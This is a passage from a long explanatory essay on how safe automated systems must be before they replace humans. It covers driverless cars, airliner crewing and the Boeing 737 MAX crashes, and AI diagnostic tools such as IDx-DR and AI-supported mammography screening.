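RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. It said this did not influence the research. Kalra's conclusions were more cautious than the headline numbers. She thought the right bar was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash against one crash could halt the industry.

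### How early release can win or lose

A simplified example shows how much the result depends on what happens after release. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year, roughly the American number, for 20 years. Cars released early start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve with use, and software updates improve the older cars too. Under the stricter policy, cars arrive ten years later but are 90% safer from the start, and people adopt them faster.

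| Years | Early release | Lives saved | Late release | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 10% of miles, 10% safer | 2,000 | None | 0 |
| 6–10 | 25% of miles, 50% safer | 25,000 | None | 0 |
| 11–15 | 40% of miles, 90% safer | 72,000 | 20% of miles, 90% safer | 36,000 |
| 16–20 | 55% of miles, 90% safer | 99,000 | 40% of miles, 90% safer | 72,000 |
| Total | | 198,000 | | 108,000 |

Releasing driverless cars early saves 90,000 more lives, but hardly any of them in the years when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. The rest are saved later, because the cars have improved and more of them are on the road by then.

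A backlash would reverse the result. Suppose that in year 5 a driverless car kills several children, the government bans the technology, and cars that are 90% safer return only in year 16, when they drive 20% of miles. Early release then saves 2,000 lives before the ban and 36,000 after it. The total of 38,000 is 70,000 fewer than late release saves. If late release carries no such risk, early release saves more lives on average only when the chance of this backlash is below about 56%.

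If the early cars never become more than 10% safer than human drivers, they save 26,000 lives in 20 years. Whether early release was the better choice depends on why the cars stopped improving. If the technology had reached its limit, releasing them was better than waiting for safer cars that would never be built. But if the company stopped improving them because it already had its licence, a stricter rule might have pushed it to do better and saved up to 82,000 more lives.

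Waiting also saves more lives than early release if small pilots can make the cars 90% safer within five years instead of ten, and people then adopt them at the faster pace (20%, 40% and finally 60% of miles). In that case waiting saves 216,000 lives, which is 18,000 more. This is the best argument for the supervised stages in the Gain and Guard framework, which let companies learn on real roads while few people are exposed. But a pilot that is too small or lasts too long leads to the deaths from delay that Kalra and Groves warned about.

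### What the public asks for

The figures of four to five times and a hundred times as safe that Koopman and Widen cite come from a survey by Liu, Yang and Xu of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Some gave the death rate they would accept from self-driving cars, and others the rate they would accept from human drivers. Goodall reports that half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles from human drivers but only 0.028 from self-driving cars, about one-seventh as many.

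Goodall also found a mistake in the survey's instructions, which gave American crash and death rates that were only about a quarter of the real ones. This made human drivers seem about four times as safe as they are. Half of the respondents accepted a rate 90% below the false figure, which is the tenfold standard, but that rate is 98% below the real figure. Goodall adds that attitudes to risk may differ between China and the United States.

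People also struggle to judge such tiny rates. In another survey that Goodall describes, Nees instead asked 504 people online to rank drivers from least to most safe. Of these, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and 66% wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they were. Most wanted it to rank in the top 5% of drivers. But a driver at the 40th percentile may believe they are at the 70th and ask for a car at the 90th. It is unclear whether this person wants a car that matches the best drivers or just one that is 20 points better than they are. Many people also go through life without a crash, so a car in the top 1% might never be allowed to crash.

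Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) also linked high safety demands to people's belief that they drive better than average. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises the other causes they found: people distrust algorithms, are angrier when a machine causes harm, and prefer a person in control even if the outcome is the same. It also criticises most surveys for asking whether people like automated cars in general, without comparing the cars with human drivers. That makes it hard to translate a change in public opinion into a safety bar.

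In Britain, research by DG Cities and government workshops suggest that regulators can win support either by raising the benchmark or by explaining that it already requires better-than-average driving.

Goodall also gives a rough estimate of how strict that standard is, which police records cannot provide. An American study recorded more than 3,500 drivers over about 30 million miles and captured even crashes too minor to report. Goodall used its data to estimate a rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles for all driving and 13.5, a third fewer, for people who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious. The gap may well be larger for serious crashes, because alcohol and speed play a bigger part in them.

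If average drivers would have 1,000 crashes, the bars compare roughly as follows, though the Tianjin figures are about deaths and Waymo's about injury crashes:

| Standard or record | Crashes |
|---|---|
| RAND's earliest release, 10% safer | 900 |
| Careful driver, by Goodall's estimate | 667 |
| Pilots in the Gain and Guard framework | 500, then 250 |
| "Tolerable" in the Tianjin survey | 200 to 250 |
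| Waymo's actual record | 179 |
| Gain and Guard, full deployment | 100 |
| "Broadly acceptable" in the Tianjin survey | 10 |

The surveys are better evidence of how people might react than of how safe the cars should be. If half of drivers overrate themselves, regulators should correct that mistake rather than base the safety standard on it. But they also have to take the likely reaction seriously, because a public that feels deceived could cause the backlash that makes early release fail. People do not always act on what they tell researchers. Waymo's passengers take half a million rides a week without waiting for a hundredfold improvement in safety, though this isn't evidence of how pedestrians feel.

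### Moral arguments for a higher bar

Some people argue that driverless cars must be much safer than human drivers because pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not agreed to the risk. But human drivers also impose this risk without consent, and a pedestrian who is in less danger than before has little reason to complain about the change. In a 2018 survey by Hulse and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

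A stronger objection to a bar below the human level is that the people put at risk have not consented. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, had no chance to agree to the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered releasing cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers, because they might then improve faster and save more lives in the end. Koopman and Widen reply that this endangers today's road users for the sake of future ones, and that the promised benefit may never come.

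Faults that repeat across a fleet are a better reason for a high bar. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, whereas one bad software update or a power cut that disables the traffic lights can affect hundreds of driverless cars at once. The safety record may not show this risk until such an event happens. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on a company's routes, and its cars normally kill 90. Once in ten years, a bad update kills another 300 before the company withdraws it. That adds an average of 30 deaths a year, for a total of 120, yet in most years the cars look safer than human drivers. If the cars normally killed 10, the same update would raise the average to only 40.

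Requiring driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers protects against dangers that nobody has measured yet, but it could keep useful cars off the road for years. Regulators could instead require companies to send each update to a few cars first and to show how the fleet behaves when traffic lights fail. Shared software also lets one successful repair reach every car, while human drivers have to learn from their own mistakes.

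In Koopman's extreme example of shifted risk, all American cars become driverless and yearly deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved. A requirement for average safety is therefore not enough, and making it stricter does not solve the problem. With a tenfold reduction in deaths, 4,000 children a year could still die at school crossings. The better remedy is to limit the risk to each group.

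Even that limit should be applied with care. Goodall calculates that American buses injure about 70 people outside the bus per 100 million miles, compared with 36 for cars, although bus passengers are much safer than car passengers. Hardly anyone wants to ban buses for this, partly because one full bus replaces many cars. A robotaxi that carries one or two people doesn't, so a limit per mile is reasonable for it.

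People also want somebody to answer for a death. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat the manufacturer provided. Arresting the owner would be absurd, but if nobody is responsible, the pedestrian's family has less protection than if a person had been driving. A good overall record doesn't excuse the company, just as a surgeon who has saved a thousand patients is still liable for carelessly killing one. Koopman and Widen would hold the software to the same legal standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for meeting it. This is an argument about liability, and the same rule would be needed even if the car were ten times as safe as a human driver.

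Families for Safe Streets has proposed such a rule, based on aviation. Up to a set amount, the company would have to compensate a victim without proof of fault. Above that amount, the company would be presumed liable unless it showed otherwise. A fund financed by the whole industry would pay victims immediately, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

Miller supports the liability rule but not the shared fund. Each airline carries its own liability and insurance, whereas the fund looks more like the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Suppose two companies of equal size cause $10 million and $90 million of harm. If they contribute by market share, each pays $50 million, so the safer company pays five times the cost of its own crashes. Families for Safe Streets suggests charging dangerous companies more, but Miller finds this too vague. Compulsory insurance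 for each company would still pay victims quickly if the law required it, and would give companies a stronger reason to prevent crashes.

The remaining argument is that machines can do better than people, so the law should expect them to. Conner compares the human benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Conner believes aviation became safe because governments required independent approval before an aircraft carried passengers, and says it is now up to 1,000 times as safe as driving per passenger-mile. By Goodall's figures, it is about 280 times as safe per mile and 15 times as safe per hour of travel. Even these smaller figures show that societies can demand far more safety than they demand of car drivers.

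But the argument supports requiring whatever improvement is reasonably possible, which need not always be tenfold. A fixed number may block a company whose cars are five times as safe as human drivers and improving, while requiring nothing more of a company that could go from ten to twenty times as safe by adding a cheap sensor. The British test, that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, would require the second company to fit the sensor.

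### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Koopman and Widen propose six conditions for an acceptable car instead of a large margin on one:

1. It is at least as safe overall as human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions.
2. It does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
3. It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it drives defensively when others make mistakes.
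4. Its maker follows the industry's own safety standards.
5. Each particular danger is low enough for regulators, whatever the car's average.
6. Its maker deals openly with questions of fairness and responsibility, and does not use a test driver or customer as a shield against blame.

They would require a car to satisfy all of these conditions, so a good result on one could not offset a bad result on another. This matches the California order better than an average does, since Waymo's record on city streets could not offset its entries into work zones. Regulators could also check the fourth condition before the cars have driven enough miles for crash statistics. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman later added the effect on the whole transport system, because cheap robotaxis could draw people away from trains and buses, which are safer.

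With six conditions, regulators could refuse a car that would save lives because it fails just one of them. Some conditions are also hard to apply consistently, especially fairness, for which Koopman and Widen leave several questions open. Regulators could reduce these problems by deciding in advance which failures would stop a fleet, perhaps a rise in pedestrian injuries, and which would only need to be fixed, such as a missing document.

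A regulator could allow cars that are clearly safer than careful drivers, forbid extra risk to any group, and let each fleet expand only as its safety record grows. This combination is more convincing than a universal tenfold bar because it would keep most of the benefit Kalra and Groves found in early release and lower the risk of a backlash. Tenfold safety would remain a sensible target, particularly for injuries that the car could have prevented.

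### If the machine is safer, should people still drive?

A high bar for machines also raises the question of why the people they would replace are held to a lower one. Regulators who require driverless cars to be ten times as safe as human drivers would keep a car that is five times as safe off the road, while still licensing people who crash five times as often.

According to Goodall, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue in *When Human Beings Are like Drunk Robots* (2017) that the law should make automated cars mandatory once they are safer than average for other road users. The title refers to their reasoning that nobody would license a robot that drove as badly as a drunk person, and that an ordinary human driver looks like that robot when compared with a much safer machine.

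The conclusion does not follow as soon as machines are safer than the average driver. A careful driver may still be safer than the machine, and many people could not afford a driverless car or live where none operates. People also value driving for its own sake, and societies accept some avoidable danger for such reasons. Goodall notes that speed limiters and alcohol locks could prevent much speeding and drunk driving, but American law does not require them in every new car.

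The case for banning human driving grows stronger as driverless cars improve and become widely available, because a driver's enjoyment is a weak reason to endanger a pedestrian. Governments could phase in a ban, starting with people who have repeatedly driven drunk, who could travel by driverless car instead of getting their licences back. These drivers are far more dangerous than average, so even a car that falls well short of the tenfold standard would make the people around them safer.

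## Airliners and the rule of two pilots

Conner presents aviation as a model for driverless cars, but airlines have kept human pilots. On a typical flight, the pilots steer by hand for only a few minutes after take-off and before landing, and the autopilot flies the rest of the way. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise.

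### What the second pilot adds

At any moment, one pilot flies the aircraft or manages the autopilot, while the other watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and checks what the first has done. If the first pilot enters an altitude of 3,000 feet instead of 13,000, the other can catch the mistake. In an engine fire, one can fly the aircraft while the other works through the emergency checklist.

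The second pilot also takes over if the first collapses. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) puts the probability that a pilot aged 55 to 65 is suddenly and completely incapacitated at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. On a ten-hour flight, each pilot would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing. If the two risks are independent, both pilots would collapse on one flight in ten billion. The true risk is higher, because food poisoning or a loss of cabin pressure can affect both at once.

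### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators set the reliability of an airliner's equipment by how much harm a failure could do:

| Severity | Typical effect | Must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew stretched to its limits, perhaps a few deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours |

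The billion-hour figure comes from the record of older airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faulty systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, so each may happen at most once in a billion hours. Regulators set this limit by comparing new aircraft with old ones, without considering pilots' skill.

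No human could meet such a standard. Even a pilot who never made a mistake would collapse about a thousand times too often.

An autopilot that only matched the average pilot would be far too unreliable. Suppose each makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. Crews in a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would then have 5,000 dangerous autopilot mistakes to catch, and people are poor at watching for rare faults. Engineers can also make autopilots much more reliable than that by duplicating equipment. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

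Such failures, like deaths in driverless cars, are too rare to measure directly, since a thousand busy airliners would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from tests of the parts and assumptions about how failures combine and what the pilots will do. A wrong assumption about the pilots can therefore invalidate the calculation.

### What Boeing expected of pilots in the 737 MAX

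Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor's reading was wrongly too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

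NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated this failure as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly at once. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but left out the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off, such as the control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

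Pilots were supposed to react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot did so with a colleague's help. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the investigators found no sign that the company told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about it.

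Relying on the pilots made the reliability requirement 10,000 times looser, because a major failure may happen once in 100,000 hours and a catastrophic one only once in a billion. That would be justified only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to respond in time, but in Boeing's test one of two pilots had failed to do so.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

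The FAA then told airlines how pilots should respond, but let the aircraft keep flying. Its analysis projected up to 15 more fatal crashes over the model's lifetime if Boeing did not correct the fault, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The FAA also assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would react successfully within ten seconds, but even that success rate is far too low. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 does not react successfully, the aircraft crashes once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for a single catastrophic failure.

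On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it with the electric trim about three seconds later. After a second push, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had advised. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests that someone had switched it back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

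Some critics blamed the airlines' maintenance and the pilots, but both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The NTSB points out that designers should limit the consequences of human error in any case. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about pilots' response times were wrong.

The crashes do not show how many pilots an airliner needs. The third pilot on the earlier flight shows that an extra pilot can help, but both aircraft that crashed had full crews. Two pilots could not make up for a design that gave them a confusing emergency and a few seconds to solve it.

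### The European study of smaller crews

Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two ways of using fewer pilots. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In *single-pilot operations*, the aircraft would carry only one pilot. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether either could be as safe as flying with today's crews.

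Rutten and colleagues listed what a crew has to deal with during cruise, from routine radio calls to engine failures, and asked what would change in each case if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on sleep and fatigue in an Airbus A320 and one on equipment failures in an A350. The pilot on duty would be alone for up to two and a half hours, including the time the other needed to wake up and catch up.

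Grogginess can impair a resting pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the proposed procedure would keep that pilot away from the controls and from decisions for a fixed time. Many pilots in the experiments found this unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to an emergency. Some emergencies would not allow any delay. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask before losing the ability to act.

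Crews who had just reunited after one pilot's rest handled a simulated engine fire as well as other crews, though they reported that it was hard to work as a team again. The result is mildly reassuring, but the study had few participants, and the pilot who had rested was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

The pilot left on duty may be drowsy too. In the sleep experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

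Incapacitation would be harder to detect with only one pilot at the controls. In a 1971 study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant checked every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long. Many cargo flights have no flight attendants. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Toilet breaks could also leave the controls unattended, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is less than the proposed time alone.

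Workload was comfortable when nothing went wrong but could become high during a complicated failure. Pilots who woke their colleague early in a developing medical emergency had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot who was alone during such an emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no general replacement for a colleague's judgement.

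The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that the idea is dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they plan to build, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work. But the companies are asking to remove a proven safeguard, so it is reasonable to make them show that the replacement is as good.

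EASA's companion report on single-pilot flights relied on published research and on the small commercial aircraft that already fly with one pilot. No second pilot would be resting on board, so automation would have to take over whenever the pilot collapsed. If pilots collapse once in a million flight hours, the aircraft would have to land itself safely in at least 999 of 1,000 cases to keep crashes from this cause to no more than one in a billion hours.

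EASA paused its work on single-pilot operations in June 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* adds that cockpits would first need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Manufacturers remained interested, and the trade press expected Airbus to continue its research.

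### The manufacturers and the unions

The manufacturers argue that cruise is the calmest part of a flight and that existing automation already handles most of it. They would add ground support, better cockpit displays and a system to detect an incapacitated pilot. Current practice partly supports them, since regulators already accept short periods with only one pilot alert. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would make that period more than three times as long and let the resting pilot leave the cockpit.

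Longer rest might also leave pilots fresher for the landing, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether it would. They expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of a plan to do so. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, believes the whole purpose of the proposal is to stretch those limits. If it is right, the proposal would save money by having two tired pilots do the work of three or four.

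In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots in every cockpit. In the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload and can take over from each other. The unions have jobs to protect, but the European study found problems with the same three functions. Their position goes beyond that evidence, however, because the federation's 2024 resolution opposes any future reduction in crews, which would rule out a smaller crew even if manufacturers proved it safer.

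Small business jets provide some evidence from real flights, though it is hard to interpret. For over 40 years, the FAA let specially trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets that it had certified for two pilots. It ended these exemptions in September 2026. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites falsified records, improper checks of pilots' skills and an accident rate about twice that of other Citations flown by one pilot.

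That comparison does not show that two pilots would have been safer, because it includes no two-pilot flights. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, so the gap would vanish if the exempted jets flew twice as many hours. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business-aviation groups have asked the agency to release its data. The problems with training are better documented, and they suggest that an exemption that depends on exceptional pilots can fail when nobody checks their ability.

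### When the machine is the fallback

Many small aircraft have only one pilot, and the passengers usually cannot fly. In 2019 Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland, which can land such an aircraft if the pilot cannot. A passenger can turn it on by pressing a button, or it can turn itself on if the pilot seems incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, informs air traffic control, lands and stops the aircraft. King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it.

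Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched on automatically. Both pilots were conscious and could have taken back control, but they chose to let it land because conditions were difficult, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. Nobody was hurt. The landing showed that the system works outside tests, though not that it works when the pilot is unconscious.

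An emergency fallback can save lives even if it is much less reliable than an autopilot. Suppose a lone pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and the aircraft always crashes as a result. A fallback that lands the aircraft safely 95 times in 100 would cut such crashes to one in 20 million hours. If an airline used the same system for every landing, one flight in 20 would crash. The main new danger is that a fallback may take over when nothing is wrong, so pilots must be able to switch it off easily. MCAS lacked that protection in practice because crews had to diagnose the fault before they knew which switches to use.

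Autoland's success does not yet justify removing a pilot from an airliner. It is an extra safeguard in a small aircraft, but in an airliner it would replace the second pilot, a safeguard that already works well. It would also have to succeed in 999 of 1,000 emergencies, and showing that would take about 3,000 landings without a failure, as with Waymo's work zones. Most of those landings could be realistic tests. Manufacturers could also install such systems in airliners that still carry two pilots. The systems would protect passengers if both pilots passed out, and they would build up a record before anyone depended on them.

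## Medical AI that decides without a doctor

Airliners must still carry two pilots, but American clinics can use a diagnostic program without a doctor checking its results. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and drugs, authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. According to Muoio, in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first AI system on the American market that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

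### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can lead to blindness unless a doctor treats it in time, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is software that lets an ordinary doctor's office do the first check. A staff member photographs each eye twice. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or a return visit in 12 months. The specialist examines everyone the software refers, but no doctor looks at the photographs of patients it clears.

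In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 900 people at ten primary care practices. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's results. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand so that the company could not adjust it during the trial.

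The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the test clears. After discussions with the FDA, IDx set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, roughly the share among participants whom the researchers had not picked for being at high risk, those rates give the following results:

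| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Software clears the patient | 26 | 726 | 752 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 248 patients referred, 74 see a specialist unnecessarily. The 26 patients whom the software wrongly clears are the more serious problem, although most have milder disease and all should be tested again a year later. In the trial, the software caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight.

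The trial did not prove that the true sensitivity is above 85%. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the plausible range runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The statistical test was easier than the targets suggest, since IDx had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The software also rejected the photographs of 33 people as too poor to judge. Ten of those people had the disease, and a clinic that sent such patients home would leave their disease undetected.

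The FDA required the software to reach a fixed score measured against expert graders, so it did not have to beat a doctor. A human benchmark might have been much lower. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the results are not directly comparable, but software that found half of cases could have matched some of the specialists and still failed the FDA's test. A fixed score is also easier to check, because nobody has to decide which doctors count as typical.

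The score covers only one disease, but a specialist examining an eye may notice signs of others. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had glaucoma. Missing such cases matters little if the patients would otherwise have seen nobody, but it matters more if a clinic uses the software to replace eye examinations that people already attend.

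IDx also accepted liability for the software's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as an exceptional arrangement in which the contract makes the manufacturer liable instead of the clinician. It follows the same logic as the immunity Britain gives the user-in-charge of a self-driving car, since a family doctor who never reads the image cannot catch the software's errors.

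### The Swedish mammography trial

AI had a smaller role in a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Half had the standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10, according to a 2023 interim report by Lång and colleagues. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

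AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings in the interim results, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so only about 12 scans in 100 got a second reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then counted the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan has seemed clear:

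| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers in the first two rows of results, which is 338 out of 420 with AI. Specificity was identical, so the extra detections did not come from calling back more healthy women.

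The trial mainly aimed to check that interval cancers did not increase. They were 12% less common with AI, but there were so few cases that the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI narrowly passed. This is good evidence that the new arrangement is about as safe as the old one with far less work, but weaker evidence that it is safer.

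The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and diagnosing those earlier may well help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. ecancer reports that fewer aggressive and advanced cancers appeared in the two years after AI-supported screening, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections mattered. It will take years to find out whether fewer women die.

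Unlike the IDx-DR trial, the Swedish trial used randomly assigned groups to compare the new system directly with the care it would replace. RDW lacked this kind of comparison for Tesla, as did EASA for smaller crews. But the trial does not show that a hospital could also drop the one radiologist who still reads low-scoring scans. Like the people who watched Mackworth's clock for rare jumps, that radiologist looks for very rare cancers in thousands of scans and may add little, but someone would have to test this before relying on it.

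### Whether adding a doctor helps

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This counts against the common assumption that a doctor and an AI together must be better than either alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they managed 69%, so the people made the AI's answers worse. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then, so the individual scores are a poor guide to today's systems. But the pattern implies that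 people may add less as the software gets better.

In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in late 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 often did not use the better answers on their screens. But the researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4, which most of the doctors had never learned to do.

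Later trials found that doctors gained more from AI help. In 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about how to treat and manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues built a chatbot that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's and explained where they differed. Doctors who used it scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted doctors was small enough to be due to chance.

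In all three trials, the doctors worked from written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. That is a large part of a doctor's job, and the AI could not have done it. The trials show that doctors add little to the analysis of a well-described case, but did not test how well an AI would do with a confused patient who forgets to mention chest pain.

Studies in real clinics are more favourable to clinicians working with AI, but they rarely test AI working alone. In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics where some staff had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Those staff made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study.

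German breast screening shows more clearly what radiologists and AI each contribute. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 460,000 women and found that radiologists who chose to use AI detected 17.6% more cancers than those who did not. When a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted a second look. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also pursued some scans that the AI had labelled normal, and found another 20 cancers. If the AI had decided alone, those 20 women would have gone undiagnosed at that screening.

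### When the combination wins

A doctor who reviews an AI's answers can correct a wrong one or overrule a right one. The combination beats the AI only if corrections outnumber the mistaken overrulings. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| AI's score alone | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overruled | Score together |
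|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% |

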